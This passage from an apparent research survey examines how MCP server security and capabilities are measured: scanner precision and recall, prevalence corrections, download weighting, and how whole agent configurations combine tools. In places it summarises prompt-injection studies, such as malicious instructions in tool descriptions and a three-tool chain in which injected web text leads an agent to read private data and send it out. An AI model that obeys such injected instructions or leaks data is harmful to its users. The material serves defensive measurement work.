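| mcp-scanner, from Cisco | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A language model alone | 126 | 64 | 51% |
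| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |

Some unconfirmed reports may be real, because the team could not always provide the login or outside service that a server needed. Even so, scanners produced between 2 and 191 reports on identical code, so the number of reports depends as much on the scanner as on the servers.

The filters that give SCAN-MCP its high precision also lower its recall. Without them, it produced 519 reports, of which the team confirmed 168. The filters removed 325 unconfirmed reports, but also 44 real findings. SCAN-MCP also missed problems that other scanners found. Among flaws in single tools, the team confirmed 105 from SCAN-MCP and 70 from AI-Infra-Guard, with only 27 in common. Capture-recapture, the method ecologists use to estimate a population from two rounds of trapping, would put the total at about 105 × 70 / 27 = 272 flaws, of which SCAN-MCP found 39%. This estimate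 is rough because scanners that look for different kinds of flaws overlap less, which inflates the total.

Much of the disagreement among scanners of agent skills also arises because they look for different things. *After the Party* (2026) found that three scanners disagreed on 38% of skills for the OpenClaw agent (23,702 of 61,990). *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on a skill registry and found pairwise kappas of only 0.045 to 0.082. One scanner, SkillSpector, warned about 75.3% of the skills that the registry rated suspicious but only 6.8% of those the registry rated malicious. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the malicious ones.

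A lack of alerts is weak evidence of safety when a scanner's recall is low. Researchers built 120 malicious servers for *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), ten for each of 12 types of attack. The scanner mcp-scan detected four of them, all with malicious instructions in their tool descriptions. This result applies to the 2025 version of mcp-scan, and servers built to cover every type of attack are not typical of those in a registry.

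### Kraishan's correction

Kraishan used hand-checked findings to correct a scanner's estimate of how common security problems are in MCP servers. The scanner searched the code of 14,353 servers from the official registry for text patterns associated with eight kinds of security problem. It flagged 1,599 servers, or 11.14%, for at least one high-severity problem.

Kraishan then labeled 414 items by hand. The paper's abstract calls them all findings, but 120 were files in which the scanner had found nothing. The other 294 were findings, 42 for each of seven kinds of problem. Kraishan multiplied the observed rate for each kind by its precision:

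| High-severity problem | Observed rate | Real, of 42 checked | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access without authentication | 9.57% | 30 | 6.83% |
| Forwarding a caller's credential | 0.68% | 33 | 0.54% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 7 | 0.18% |

Few servers have more than one kind of problem, so adding the corrected rates gives a combined rate of about 7.6%. Each kind needs its own correction because the raw scan overstated command injection sixfold but credential forwarding only slightly. Kraishan did the labeling alone and counted undecidable cases as false alarms, which may make the precision figures somewhat low.

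Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add the problems that the scanner missed. The full relationship is:

true rate = observed rate × precision / recall

If recall were 50%, the true rate would be twice the precision-corrected rate. Kraishan therefore calls the corrected rates lower bounds, but treats the undercount as small because only 2 of the 120 unflagged files (1.7%) contained a real problem.

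That 1.7% is a share of files, while the 7.6% is a share of servers. The scan covered about 17 files per server. If 1.7% of unflagged files had a missed problem and these were spread at random, about 25% of servers would have at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.017)¹⁷ ≈ 0.25

The 95% interval for the file rate (0.5% to 5.9%) gives a range of about 8% to 65% of servers. The estimate is based on two files, and it is too high if missed problems cluster in the same servers. But it shows that the true rate could be several times 7.6%.

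Both missed problems involved credential forwarding. Kraishan reports 94% recall for credential forwarding within the labeled sample, where 33 of the 35 real cases had been flagged. This figure can't be used as the recall for the whole registry, because the sample included 42 flagged credential-forwarding findings but only 120 unflagged files, and unflagged files make up the vast majority of the 248,817 scanned.

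The scanner found no hidden instructions to the model in any server's tool descriptions. Correcting for precision would leave this rate at zero, no matter how many cases the scanner missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a language model that checks the work of transaction agents, concludes that a near-zero rate from a checker with low recall is weak evidence of the true rate. Kraishan likewise limits the result to openly worded attacks that the scanner's patterns could match.

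### From the apparent rate to the true one

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They call recall sensitivity (Se). Specificity (Sp) is the share of items without the property that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged. If the true prevalence is π, the apparent rate is the sum of the correct detections and the false alarms:

apparent rate = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

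Solving for π gives the formula that *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives:

π = (apparent rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The formula fails when Se + Sp = 1, because the classifier then flags items with and without the property at the same rate.

Take an invented registry with 10,000 tools, of which 100 can make payments. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would give these results:

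| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 payment tools | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 other tools | 495 | 9,405 |

The classifier is right about 95% of the tools, but it flags 585 of them, or 5.85%, nearly six times the true share. Its precision is only 15%. Multiplying 585 by the precision gives 90 payment tools, which still leaves out the 10 that it missed. The full formula gives the right answer:

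π = (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01

The same error rates have little effect on estimates of common capabilities. If 40% of the tools were action tools, the classifier would flag 39%, with a precision of 92%. Precision measured in one registry therefore can't safely be applied to another where the property is more or less common. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better, provided the tools in both registries are equally hard to classify.

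Correcting the estimate for a rare capability requires a very accurate measure of specificity. In the payment example, assuming a specificity of 97% instead of 95% would raise the corrected share from 1% to 3.3%. If researchers checked 100 non-payment tools and found that the classifier left 95 unflagged, the 95% interval for specificity would be about 89% to 98%. The corrected share could then be anywhere from zero to about 4%.

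*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include uncertainty about a classifier's sensitivity and specificity in the final interval. Its variance formula weights the uncertainty in specificity by (1 − π)² and the uncertainty in sensitivity by π², where π is the share of tools that have the capability. If 1% of tools have it, those weights are 0.98 and 0.0001. Most of the hand-checking should therefore go to tools without the capability, although researchers are usually more interested in the tools that have it.

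Stein's estimate of 8.1% for the share of payment servers can't be corrected for classification errors, because agreement rates don't give sensitivity and specificity separately. The true share would be 3.6% with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, but 12% with 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

Error rates can also differ between popular and obscure servers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that if a model makes more mistakes on widely seen content, a correction based on error rates from an ordinary sample will be wrong. The same applies when researchers weight tools by downloads, because one wrong label on a very popular server can outweigh hundreds of correct labels on obscure ones.

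### What scanner makers can claim

A scanner maker can fairly report how many servers matched its rules, how many it could not examine, and what share of a hand-checked sample of matches were real flaws. To claim that a given share of servers is vulnerable, the maker also needs to estimate what the scanner missed. Even a scanner that does very well in testing may raise many false alarms across a registry. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports that its scanner found the flaws in 120 of 130 vulnerable servers and flagged none of 130 servers without known flaws. The second result is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 2.8%, which would mean almost 700 false alarms in a registry of 24,000 servers.

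Scanner makers can also mistake a missing result for a clean one. Schipper (2026) argues in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* that dashboards typically show both in green. Schipper runs MCP Observatory, which put 63% of 74,101 servers in its lowest risk band. It labels 1,944 servers "insufficient evidence" because they would have received a good grade without any analysis of their code. Its permission detector raised no flags for 82% of the servers whose tools it had recorded. Schipper takes this to mean that a keyword search found no keywords, not that those servers are safe.

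Commercial interests can push published rates in either direction. Security vendors benefit if servers look dangerous, while directories benefit if the servers they list look safe. Researchers who test their own scanners, as Zha and colleagues did, also have a stake in the results. But a commercial scanner doesn't necessarily produce many alerts, as Cisco's two reports on 100 servers show.

In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro used an AI agent to scan about 19,000 server repositories. It reported 17,558 flaws, which a second pass reduced to just over 15,000. Another agent reviewed a random 2,287 of these and kept 438. Oliveira and Fiser checked the 438 by hand and found that only 93 were exploitable, or 4.1% of the 2,287.

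Their estimate of how many repositories are vulnerable is less careful. They multiplied the 4.1% by 19,000 repositories to get about 770, but the 4.1% is a share of reported flaws. Multiplying it by the 15,000 reported flaws gives about 610 exploitable flaws, which would be in fewer repositories, since the 93 flaws they confirmed were in only 68. Their upper estimate of 1,650 assumes that the last agent missed up to 40% of the real flaws, but they did not measure how many it missed.

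The definition of a vulnerability can affect the measured rate more than any of these errors. Oliveira and Fiser did not count missing authentication, because most MCP servers are known to lack it. In Kraishan's study, network access without authentication was the largest category, and leaving it out would reduce the corrected high-severity rate from about 7.6% to 0.7%.

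## What is published compared with what is used

A registry lists each server once, however many people install it, but downloads are concentrated on very few servers. In Stein's data, the 13 most downloaded servers on npm accounted for 79.3% of server downloads there. On PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, the top 13 accounted for 42.9%.

Stein calculated the shares of different tools in two ways. The published share counts every tool once, while the download-weighted share weights each tool by its server's downloads from npm and PyPI between November 2024 and February 2026.

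| | Published share | Download-weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| Perception tools | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning tools | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action tools | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Tools on general-purpose servers | 14.3% | 45.4% |
| Servers mainly for software and IT | 68% | 90% |

Official servers, which are published by registered companies such as PayPal, Google and GitHub, provide 4.8% of the tools (8,469) but received 58% of the downloads (45 million of 78 million). A random sample of published tools would therefore consist mostly of tools that few people install.

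### One install as a use of every tool

npm and PyPI count downloads of packages, and a package contains a whole server. To get from servers to tools, Stein treats one install as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has d downloads and n tools, of which a are action tools, the share is a sum over all servers:

action share = Σ(d × a) / Σ(d × n)

This rule gives extra weight to servers with many tools. Suppose a browser server has 20 tools, 15 of them for actions such as clicking and typing, and a documentation server has two tools that only look things up. Each has 1,000 downloads. The rule gives an action share of 15,000 / 22,000, or 68%. If each download instead counted as one use, split evenly among the server's tools, the share would be 37.5%. Both figures could be far from the truth, because an agent might consult the documentation a hundred times for every click.

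The 64.8% for action tools depends on this rule, and the published data don't show how much. The comparison for software and IT servers (68% against 90%) is safer because it counts whole servers.

### The rise of action tools

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among servers from registered companies. Stein attributes most of the increase to servers that let an agent operate a browser, a phone or a desktop, such as Microsoft's Playwright server for web browsing. General-purpose tools also rose, from 41% to 50% of downloads, while the general-purpose share of published servers stayed near 21%.

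Stein recorded each server's tools only once, so the measured rise comes from people downloading different servers, not from existing servers adding action tools.

The 27% is less reliable than the 65%. Monthly downloads were only about 80,000 in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026, so a few servers could easily have determined the early percentages. The later percentages also depend on how Claude labeled a few very popular servers. But it would be hard to mistake a server that clicks and types in a browser for one that only reads, so labeling errors probably don't explain the whole rise.

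### Reweighting a test result

The difference between the two sets of shares can change the result of a safety test. Suppose a developer tests an agent on tools drawn at random from Stein's list. The agent makes a harmful mistake in 2% of tests with perception tools, 1% with reasoning tools and 10% with action tools. These rates are invented. The average depends on the mix of tools:

Published shares: 0.506 × 2% + 0.134 × 1% + 0.360 × 10% ≈ 4.7%

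Download-weighted shares: 0.317 × 2% + 0.033 × 1% + 0.648 × 10% ≈ 7.1%

The agent behaves identically in both calculations, yet the second failure rate is about one and a half times the first.

The developer doesn't need new tests to get the second figure. Let p be the published share of a type of tool, q its download-weighted share and f its failure rate. The average the developer wants is Σqf, which equals Σp(q/p)f. Each result from the original tests therefore gets the weight w = q/p:

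| Type of tool | Tests out of 1,000 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 506 | 0.317 / 0.506 = 0.63 |
| Reasoning | 134 | 0.033 / 0.134 = 0.25 |
| Action | 360 | 0.648 / 0.360 = 1.80 |

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because the result now depends heavily on the 360 tests with action tools. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted tests that would be about as informative:

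effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw² = 998² / 1,373 ≈ 725

The 1,000 tests therefore have an effective sample size of about 730. This formula assumes that results vary equally for every type of tool. Here they vary most for action tools, which also have the largest weight, so the true figure is closer to 600. A developer can avoid this loss by drawing more action tools from the start.

Reweighting by type corrects only the mix of types and assumes that popular action tools fail as often as obscure ones. If the agent failed in only 5% of tests with the popular ones, perhaps because their descriptions are better, the download-weighted average would be 3.9%, lower than the published average instead of higher.

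Weighting each server by its own downloads would deal with that problem but make the estimates much less precise. Because 13 servers have 79.3% of the npm downloads, even testing every npm server would give an estimate no more precise than testing about 21 equally weighted ones. A better approach would be to test the most popular servers thoroughly and take a random sample of the rest.

### What download counts miss

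Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers (20%) to download data. People may still use the others, for example by running them from source code or connecting to them remotely. The matched servers are also slightly more likely to have action tools (64% have at least one, compared with 57.6% of all servers). The matching, rather than popularity, could therefore explain a small part of the gap between published and download-weighted shares.

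Remote servers are the largest omission from download counts. For *Ads for Agents* (2026), Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues contacted 332,130 remote addresses in November, of which 101,363 listed their tools without a login and 159,724 required credentials. Their census included only 122,656 packages with a published release. Some of the addresses are probably copies of the same program, but most of the servers a host could connect to have no download count.

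The open remote servers seem to publish a mix of tools similar to the one in Stein's data. Pouryousef and colleagues used safety annotations and tool names to classify 32.0% of their 1.18 million tools as not read-only, and could not classify another 15.8%. These figures don't show which of the tools agents use.

Download counts also leave out the ready-made connectors in chat programs, which users switch on without installing anything. Installs from a company's private copies of packages don't add to the public count either. If Ana's computer stores a copy of the notes server, a year of daily use may add only one download.

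Automated systems have the opposite effect. A company that tests its software on a fresh virtual machine each time can add hundreds of downloads a day, even if no agent calls a tool. Software teams automate installs much more than accountants do, and they also use browser control to test websites. *Building MCP servers in the real world* (Orosz and Nilsson, 2025) quotes engineers who use the Playwright server for this. Automated installs could therefore inflate the shares of software tools, general-purpose tools and action tools.

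Stein warns that the download data may mostly reflect developers trying out tools, not using them routinely. The trend toward action tools is still informative, but it is a trend in what developers install from two package registries.

### Other measures of popularity

Stein compared the downloads with Smithery's own use counts for January to August 2025, which include remote servers. According to the paper's main text, IT tools made up 80% of uses on Smithery and 90% of downloads, which suggests only a slight bias toward developers. But the detailed table in the appendix gives lower figures for Smithery:

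| Software and IT | Smithery uses | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Counted by server | 65% | 90% |
| Counted by tool | 75% | 94% |

By these figures, the gap is 19 to 25 percentage points instead of 10. Scientific and technical research differs even more in relative terms, with 23% of server uses on Smithery but 3% of downloads. When Stein counts by tool, the 23% falls to 6%, so the higher figure probably comes from popular servers with few tools each. Timing could also explain some of the difference, because most of the downloads came after August 2025.

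Interest, as measured by GitHub stars, is also concentrated in a few servers. *MCP in Practice* (Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Social Science Research Council, covers 2,874 servers collected from PulseMCP. The ten most-starred servers had 45.7% of the stars, and the top 10% had 88.3%. In Stein's data, the top 10% of servers had 93.1% of npm downloads and 74.5% of PyPI downloads.

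Computer and web automation received 24.8% of the stars, software engineering 24.7%, and databases and search 23.1%. Rosenblat and colleagues describe these as shares of use, but they acknowledge in an appendix that stars don't measure downloads and don't necessarily measure popularity. A star also applies to a whole repository. The most-starred entry, Browser Use, had 61,000 stars, but developers also use it as an ordinary software library without MCP.

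Stars and downloads have different weaknesses. Automated installs add to download counts but not to stars, and people rarely remove a star when they stop using a project. Since a few servers get most of the attention by both measures, the concentration is probably real. The evidence for the exact shares of different tools is much weaker.

The configuration files that Tounoussi and colleagues collected could be a better measure of use than downloads. A server counts once for each project that declares it, however often an automated system reinstalls it, and the declarations include remote servers. Weighting Stein's labels by declarations instead of downloads would show how much the action share depends on repeated installs, at least for projects with public configuration files.

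Even with perfect records, researchers would have to choose whether to count users or sessions. For popular public servers, Orosz and Nilsson report thousands of daily users but millions of daily sessions. Counting users would give each person equal weight, while counting sessions would give more weight to servers that automated agents contact repeatedly.

### Evidence from AI platforms

Stein also compared MCP tools with usage studies from several AI platforms. Two of them need an introduction: Comet is a browser agent from the company Perplexity, and OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many different models. The comparison covers several groups of occupations. For computer and mathematical occupations, the largest group in Stein's data, the shares were:

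| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot, 2024 | Conversations | 6.5% |
| Comet, 2025 | Queries | 30.4% |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | Conversations | 36.0% |
| ChatGPT, 2024–2025 | Usage | 36.6% |
| Claude API, November 2025 | Usage | 51.7% |
| OpenRouter, 2025 | Tokens (pieces of text) | 58.0% |
| MCP tools, published | Tools | 65.8% |
| MCP tools, download-weighted | Downloads | 92.0% |

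On this measure, the published share is closer to every platform's figure than the download-weighted share is, so weighting by downloads doesn't always bring an estimate nearer to actual use. The comparison is loose, since many of the conversations involved no tools, and people who install MCP servers may do more technical work than other AI users. None of the platform studies reports a share for action tools or general-purpose tools, so they can't be used to check the 64.8% or the 45.4%.

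Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is more directly relevant because it examines individual tool calls. It uses a random sample of 998,481 calls from Anthropic's public API, which developers use to build products on its models. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering. The share of deployed agents that do software engineering may be lower, because an agent that edits files 200 times counts 200 times.

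Claude judged only 0.8% of the calls to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A large share of the tools could still be action tools, because an agent can usually undo an edit to a file and may rarely call an action tool it has. Claude also judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits because Claude sometimes identified involvement where there was none.

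### Which tools coding agents call

Full logs of coding agent sessions show which tools the agents call, including tools that no registry lists. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to record their work with agents in public repositories. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions that GitHub displays publicly, so developers didn't have to opt in. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) describes a workshop where biology curators used the coding agent Claude Code.

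| Study | Tool calls | Shell commands | Reading, searching and editing files | MCP tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | 1,996,558 | 46% | 39% | 1.4% |
| Richards and colleagues | 28,487,431 | 37.4% | 39.9% | Not counted separately |
| *Agents for Everyone* | 5,816 | 47% | 27% | 13%, from one server |

In the recorded developer sessions, only 27,327 of about two million calls went to MCP tools that users had installed. Coding agents mostly used the host's built-in tools for files and commands. A registry sample would contain none of those tools, although some MCP servers offer similar functions.

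The same logs allow a rough check on the share of actions. File edits and writes make up 16% of the calls Baumann and colleagues counted. Adding every shell command raises the total to 62%, close to Stein's 64.8%. However, many shell commands only list or display files, so the true share is probably well below 62%. The similarity is weak support for the download-weighted figure, especially since almost none of these calls went to MCP tools.

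Both large collections draw on a narrow range of sources. About 16% of the sessions in Baumann and colleagues' data come from the repository of the company that makes the recording tool. Richards and colleagues' sessions cover far more projects, but nearly all are from GitHub's Copilot agent, and the projects are public with at least ten stars.

MCP tools can account for a much larger share of calls in other kinds of work. At the workshop, 13% of calls went to a single MCP server for looking up scientific terms. The sample is small and the organizers had prepared exercises, but the curators also had a specialist database to consult, which most programmers don't.

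Querying company data may be a more common use. Jeremiah Lowin, who created FastMCP, a popular framework for writing servers, told Orosz and Nilsson that perhaps ten public servers get heavy use and many others get almost none. Lowin thinks the typical user connects an agent to an internal server to query the company's data. Lowin's company talks mostly to teams that build internal servers, so this impression may be one-sided. If it is right, much of MCP's use is missing from both the download counts and the public coding logs.

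## From single servers to whole configurations

Weighting servers by downloads brings a survey closer to practice, but it still counts them one at a time. An agent has its whole configuration available at once, including several things that no registry entry records. The table adds a few details to Ana's invented configuration:

| Part | In Ana's configuration | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Several servers | Notes and tickets | The agent can copy text from one to the other |
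| Built-in tools | A file editor and a command line | The agent can delete notes without using the notes server |
| Credentials | A key for the ticket service | The key determines which tickets the agent can read or change |
| Approval settings | Auto-run for every tool | Ana doesn't see a deletion before it happens |
| Instructions | "Keep my notes private" | The agent will probably comply, but nothing enforces it |

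Even the list of tools can depend on credentials. GitHub's server hides tools that a user's classic access token doesn't permit (GitHub, 2026). Users can also limit the server to specific tools. An example file from GitHub (2025) allows only two, for reading files and reading issues. An optional lockdown mode keeps text by outside contributors to public repositories away from the agent, which reduces the risk from malicious instructions. Two people who install this server from the same registry entry can therefore give their agents very different powers.

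The host also affects what a server can reach. A file server can query Claude Code for the folders it may use. According to Anthropic's documentation, older versions of Claude Code returned only the folder where the session started, while newer ones also return every other folder the user has granted access to. Updating the host can therefore widen a server's access without any change to the server.

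Approval settings can be detailed. Claude Code first checks rules that deny a call, then rules that require asking the user, then rules that allow it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A rule that denies all commands for Amazon's cloud therefore overrides one that allows listing files stored there.

The social science study *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) includes a real permission file for Claude Code. The file lets the agent edit files and run most shell commands without asking, but denies web search, page fetching and the download commands `curl` and `wget`. A Python script could still download a page, so whether the agent is offline depends on the sandbox, which the file also turns on.

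Written instructions are the most common part of the configurations that developers publish. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,853 GitHub repositories with settings for AI coding tools. Of these, 90.6% had a context file, a text with project information and rules that the agent loads in each session.

### Capabilities that appear only in combination

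Imagine a registry in which 10% of servers can only read private data and another 10% can only send data out. No server can do both, so a survey of single servers would find none that could leak private data by itself. But about 15% of random sets of five servers contain at least one of each kind:

1 − 2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.147

The formula starts with all possible sets and subtracts the 59% without a reader and the 59% without a sender. It then adds back the 33% that have neither, because it has subtracted them twice. The share rises quickly with the number of servers:

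| Servers in the set | Sets with both kinds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 7 | 25% |
| 10 | 41% |

Built-in tools raise these figures. If the host can already read Ana's files, a single server that sends data out is enough, and 41% of random sets of five contain one (1 − 0.9⁵). With a command line and internet access, the agent could leak data without any servers.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examines an attack that needs three kinds of tool: one that brings in outside text, such as a web page with hidden instructions, one that reads private data, and one that sends data over the network. Among the real servers it studied, 121 had the first kind, 149 had the second and 89 had the third, but only two had all three. There are about 1.6 million ways to pick one server from each group, including a few that pick the same server more than once. A count of single servers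 therefore reveals little about whole configurations, although people may run very few of those combinations.

Zha and colleagues tested whether harmful chains of tools depend on the whole chain. Nearly a third of their reports of suspected flaws (8,422) involved a chain. In the 100 servers they checked by hand, they confirmed 19 chains and then tried the final step of each by itself. None of those steps produced the harmful effect alone, so testing only the final steps would have missed all 19 chains.

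### Why real sets are not random draws

People choose servers for a job, which often involves moving information between services. Lukas Kurucz, an engineer at the language-learning company Preply, told Orosz and Nilsson about an agent that reads code changes through the GitHub server and documents them through the Atlassian server. Theo Windebank at the startup Gradient Labs had Claude Code sort test results in a Notion database, then used the server for Linear, a task tracker, to turn them into tickets. If such uses are typical, servers that read data and servers that send it appear together in configurations more often than they would by chance.

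Other habits have the opposite effect. Someone with a good web search server has little reason to add another, and on computers that hold customer records, a company may ban servers that send data out.

In the invented registry, 41% of random sets of five contain a reader and 41% contain a sender. The published shares are compatible with anywhere from 0% of sets containing both, if users always kept the two apart, to 41%, if they always paired them. The figure could exceed 41% if readers and senders are more popular than other servers.

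The number of servers in a typical configuration is also uncertain. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* describes a survey by the software vendor Zuplo in which most MCP users had two to seven servers configured. In the invented registry, going from two servers to seven would raise the share of configurations with both kinds of server from 2% to 25%. A vendor's respondents may also be more enthusiastic about MCP than most users.

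*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* cites a finding by Guo and colleagues that 80.9% of clients connect to a single server. That figure doesn't contradict the Zuplo survey, because Guo and colleagues examined client programs, not how many servers people install.

### Server declarations in public code

The MCP-Eco dataset provides the most direct evidence of which servers people configure. Tounoussi and colleagues searched GitHub for configuration files that contain the key `mcpServers`, and searched public code more widely for programs that use MCP. This gave them 16,165 repositories that might use servers. In each one, they requested files at twelve fixed paths, such as `.mcp.json`, where Claude Code keeps a project's shared servers, and `.cursor/mcp.json`, the Cursor equivalent. They counted each server in each file as one declaration, for a total of 9,200.

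The researchers matched declarations to known servers by package identifier, web address or server name. For Ana's notes server, the package `@example/notes-server` would identify the program. A name is weaker evidence, because users choose the names in their own files, and many different servers could be called "notes." The researchers also acknowledge that one matching rule can link a single word in a launch command to the wrong server.

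They have not yet measured the precision of these matches. The dataset records which rule produced each match, so other researchers can keep only the matches made by package. Checking 100 random matches for each rule by hand would show which rules are reliable.

The 5,975 matched declarations include only 5,138 distinct repository-server pairs, because a project can declare the same server more than once. Counting declarations therefore gives extra weight to projects that do this.

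Tounoussi and colleagues propose using the data to find out which servers projects declare together, but no published study seems to have done this yet. If 200 of 1,000 files declare a GitHub server and 100 declare a Jira server, chance would put both in about 20 files. If 60 files had both, developers would be combining them three times as often as chance predicts. Grouping servers by file would be better than grouping them by repository, because a repository can have one file that Claude Code reads and another that Cursor reads.

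Even a complete file may not show everything an agent has. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's command-line tool by default saves a new server privately for one project. Users can also save it privately for all their projects, and only a third option writes it to the shared `.mcp.json`. A public file with one server could therefore belong to a developer whose agent has five. Saved approvals are private too, because Claude Code keeps them in a file that developers don't commit to the repository.

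The dataset misses some hosts because of its method. Galster and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot's MCP settings are on GitHub's website, not in project files, and that OpenAI's Codex keeps its settings in TOML, which a JSON parser can't read. Sample settings for GitHub's server use the key `servers`, so a parser that looks only for `mcpServers` would miss them too.

In February 2026, fewer than 20% of the repositories set up for Claude Code or Cursor in Galster and colleagues' sample had a file for MCP servers. Perhaps few of these projects use MCP, or perhaps their developers keep the settings private. Most of the configuration files in the sample seem to come from projects that use coding agents, since 72.1% of the sampled repositories also had code changes credited to AI tools.

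### Whether a tool call waits for approval

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* examines applications that use MCP servers, such as chat programs and coding assistants, rather than the servers themselves. It covers 1,723 open-source applications, each with at least ten GitHub stars. GPT-5-mini labeled each application from its code and README. In a check of 30 applications, 96.5% of its labels were correct, excluding cases where its answer was uncertain.

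Most of the applications (85.2%) keep the server list in files, but only 30.7% of those applications use the name `mcp.json`. The other 14.8% of applications keep the list only in a database. A search for a few standard file names will therefore miss many configurations, even if the files are public.

Most of the applications (77.2%) have an allowed list, which lets users switch servers or tools on and off in advance. Only 37.2% can pause a call until the user approves it. The commonest pattern is to record what happens and let the user choose tools beforehand, without an approval step:

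| Controls in the application | Share |
|---|---|
| Logging and an allowed list, but no approval step | 40.0% |
| Logging, an allowed list and an approval step | 32.3% |
| Logging only | 16.4% |
| None of the three | 3.5% |
| Other combinations | 7.8% |

Even with the same notes server, whether Ana's budget survives could depend on which chat program she uses. If the agent calls `clean_note` in NextChat, the program logs the call and sends it straight to the server. ChatMCP first shows a dialog that Ana has to answer.

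The 62.8% figure is the share of applications in the study without an approval step, not the share of deployed agents that run without approval. The study gives a small project the same weight as a program with a million users and leaves out closed-source hosts such as Claude Desktop and Cursor, which ask for approval by default. Developer tools and infrastructure make up 31% of the applications, and some of them may have no user to ask. However, an application counts as having an approval step even if most of its users have turned it off.

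### When tools get in each other's way

Tools that work well separately can make an agent less effective when combined. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* covers 1,470 servers that researchers took from Smithery and Docker's registry and launched in 2025. Of the tools on these servers, 775 (about 6%) had the same name as a tool on another server. The most common of these names was `search`, which appeared on 32 servers.

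In a random set of five servers, the chance that at least two have a tool called `search` is about 1 in 220. Real sets may have more clashes, because an office worker could easily combine servers for email, documents and chat that each have a search tool. Some software stops with an error when names clash, while Claude Code adds a prefix to tell the tools apart. The benchmark *MCP-Atlas* (2026) assumes that servers have no tools in common.

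Tools can cause confusion even when their names differ. In an example from Microsoft, a team of agents has a web browser, a command line and GitHub's server, which can all do many of the same tasks. If an agent switches to another branch of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch, and the next agent could edit the wrong version. The example is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure how often such mistakes happen.

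A list of installed servers also doesn't show which tools a developer has turned off. Most servers in the survey had four tools or fewer, but GitHub's had 91 and Playwright's had 29, so a developer with both would have 120 tools before counting the built-in ones. OpenAI allowed at most 128 at the time and recommended fewer than 20. Cursor and the coding assistant Cline allowed only 40, according to *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025), because each tool makes the prompt longer. In Cursor or Cline, the developer would have had to turn off at least 80 tools.

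These limits date from 2025, and newer models may handle long lists better. Server developers have also adapted. GitHub reported in January 2026 that it had halved its server's token use, saving about 23,000 tokens.

The tool list in a configuration can also understate how many tools the agent can use. The agent in *TheMCPCompany* (2025) connects to a gateway server with just two tools, which it uses to find and call any of more than 18,000 others.

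One tool's output can weaken the user's instructions. In Microsoft's tests, 16 tools each returned more than 128,000 tokens, enough to overflow the context window of GPT-4o, a popular model at the time. If the host makes room by cutting the oldest text, it could remove Ana's instruction to keep her notes private.

### Private servers and built-in connectors

Public repositories mostly show how programmers set up agents for programming. The company-internal servers that Orosz and Nilsson describe serve a much wider range of people. At the travel company GetYourGuide, customer service staff use an internal server to look up bookings and refunds. At an aerospace company, people who aren't software engineers use internal servers to combine data on earthquakes, floods and wildfires. These servers would not normally appear in a public registry or in MCP-Eco.

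Many real configurations probably mix public and private servers. At the payments company Razorpay, product managers and designers can build an app with the company's open-source design server, test it with the Playwright server and put it online through an internal deployment server. A registry sample could include the first two servers but not the deployment server, which changes a live system.

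Internal servers can also differ from public ones that do the same job. One engineer's team uses only servers it built, even for GitHub and Jira, because it tailors them closely to its needs. Jeremiah Lowin, the creator of FastMCP, points to a feature that lets a server request the user's confirmation in the middle of a call. Most hosts didn't support it in late 2025, so developers of a public payment server couldn't rely on it, but a company that controls both the host and the server can. Internal tools may therefore have better safeguards than public ones, but they also reach more sensitive data, so it is unclear which are riskier.

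Orosz and Nilsson's evidence comes from 46 engineers who chose to respond and from two MCP experts. It shows that important uses are missing from public data, but it can't show what share of all configurations those uses make up.

Built-in connectors don't appear in public repositories or download counts, because users can switch them on without writing a configuration file or downloading a package. Someone whose agent manages email and appointments through these connectors would be missing from both sources, though many people without technical skills may use agents this way.

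### Public tools as an early sign

Stein argues that public tools can still show what other users will have later. A developer published an unofficial Google Calendar server on GitHub on December 5, 2024. Anthropic added a Google Calendar connector to Claude.ai in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. Anyone watching public servers could have seen the capability about four months before Anthropic's connector and eight months before OpenAI's.

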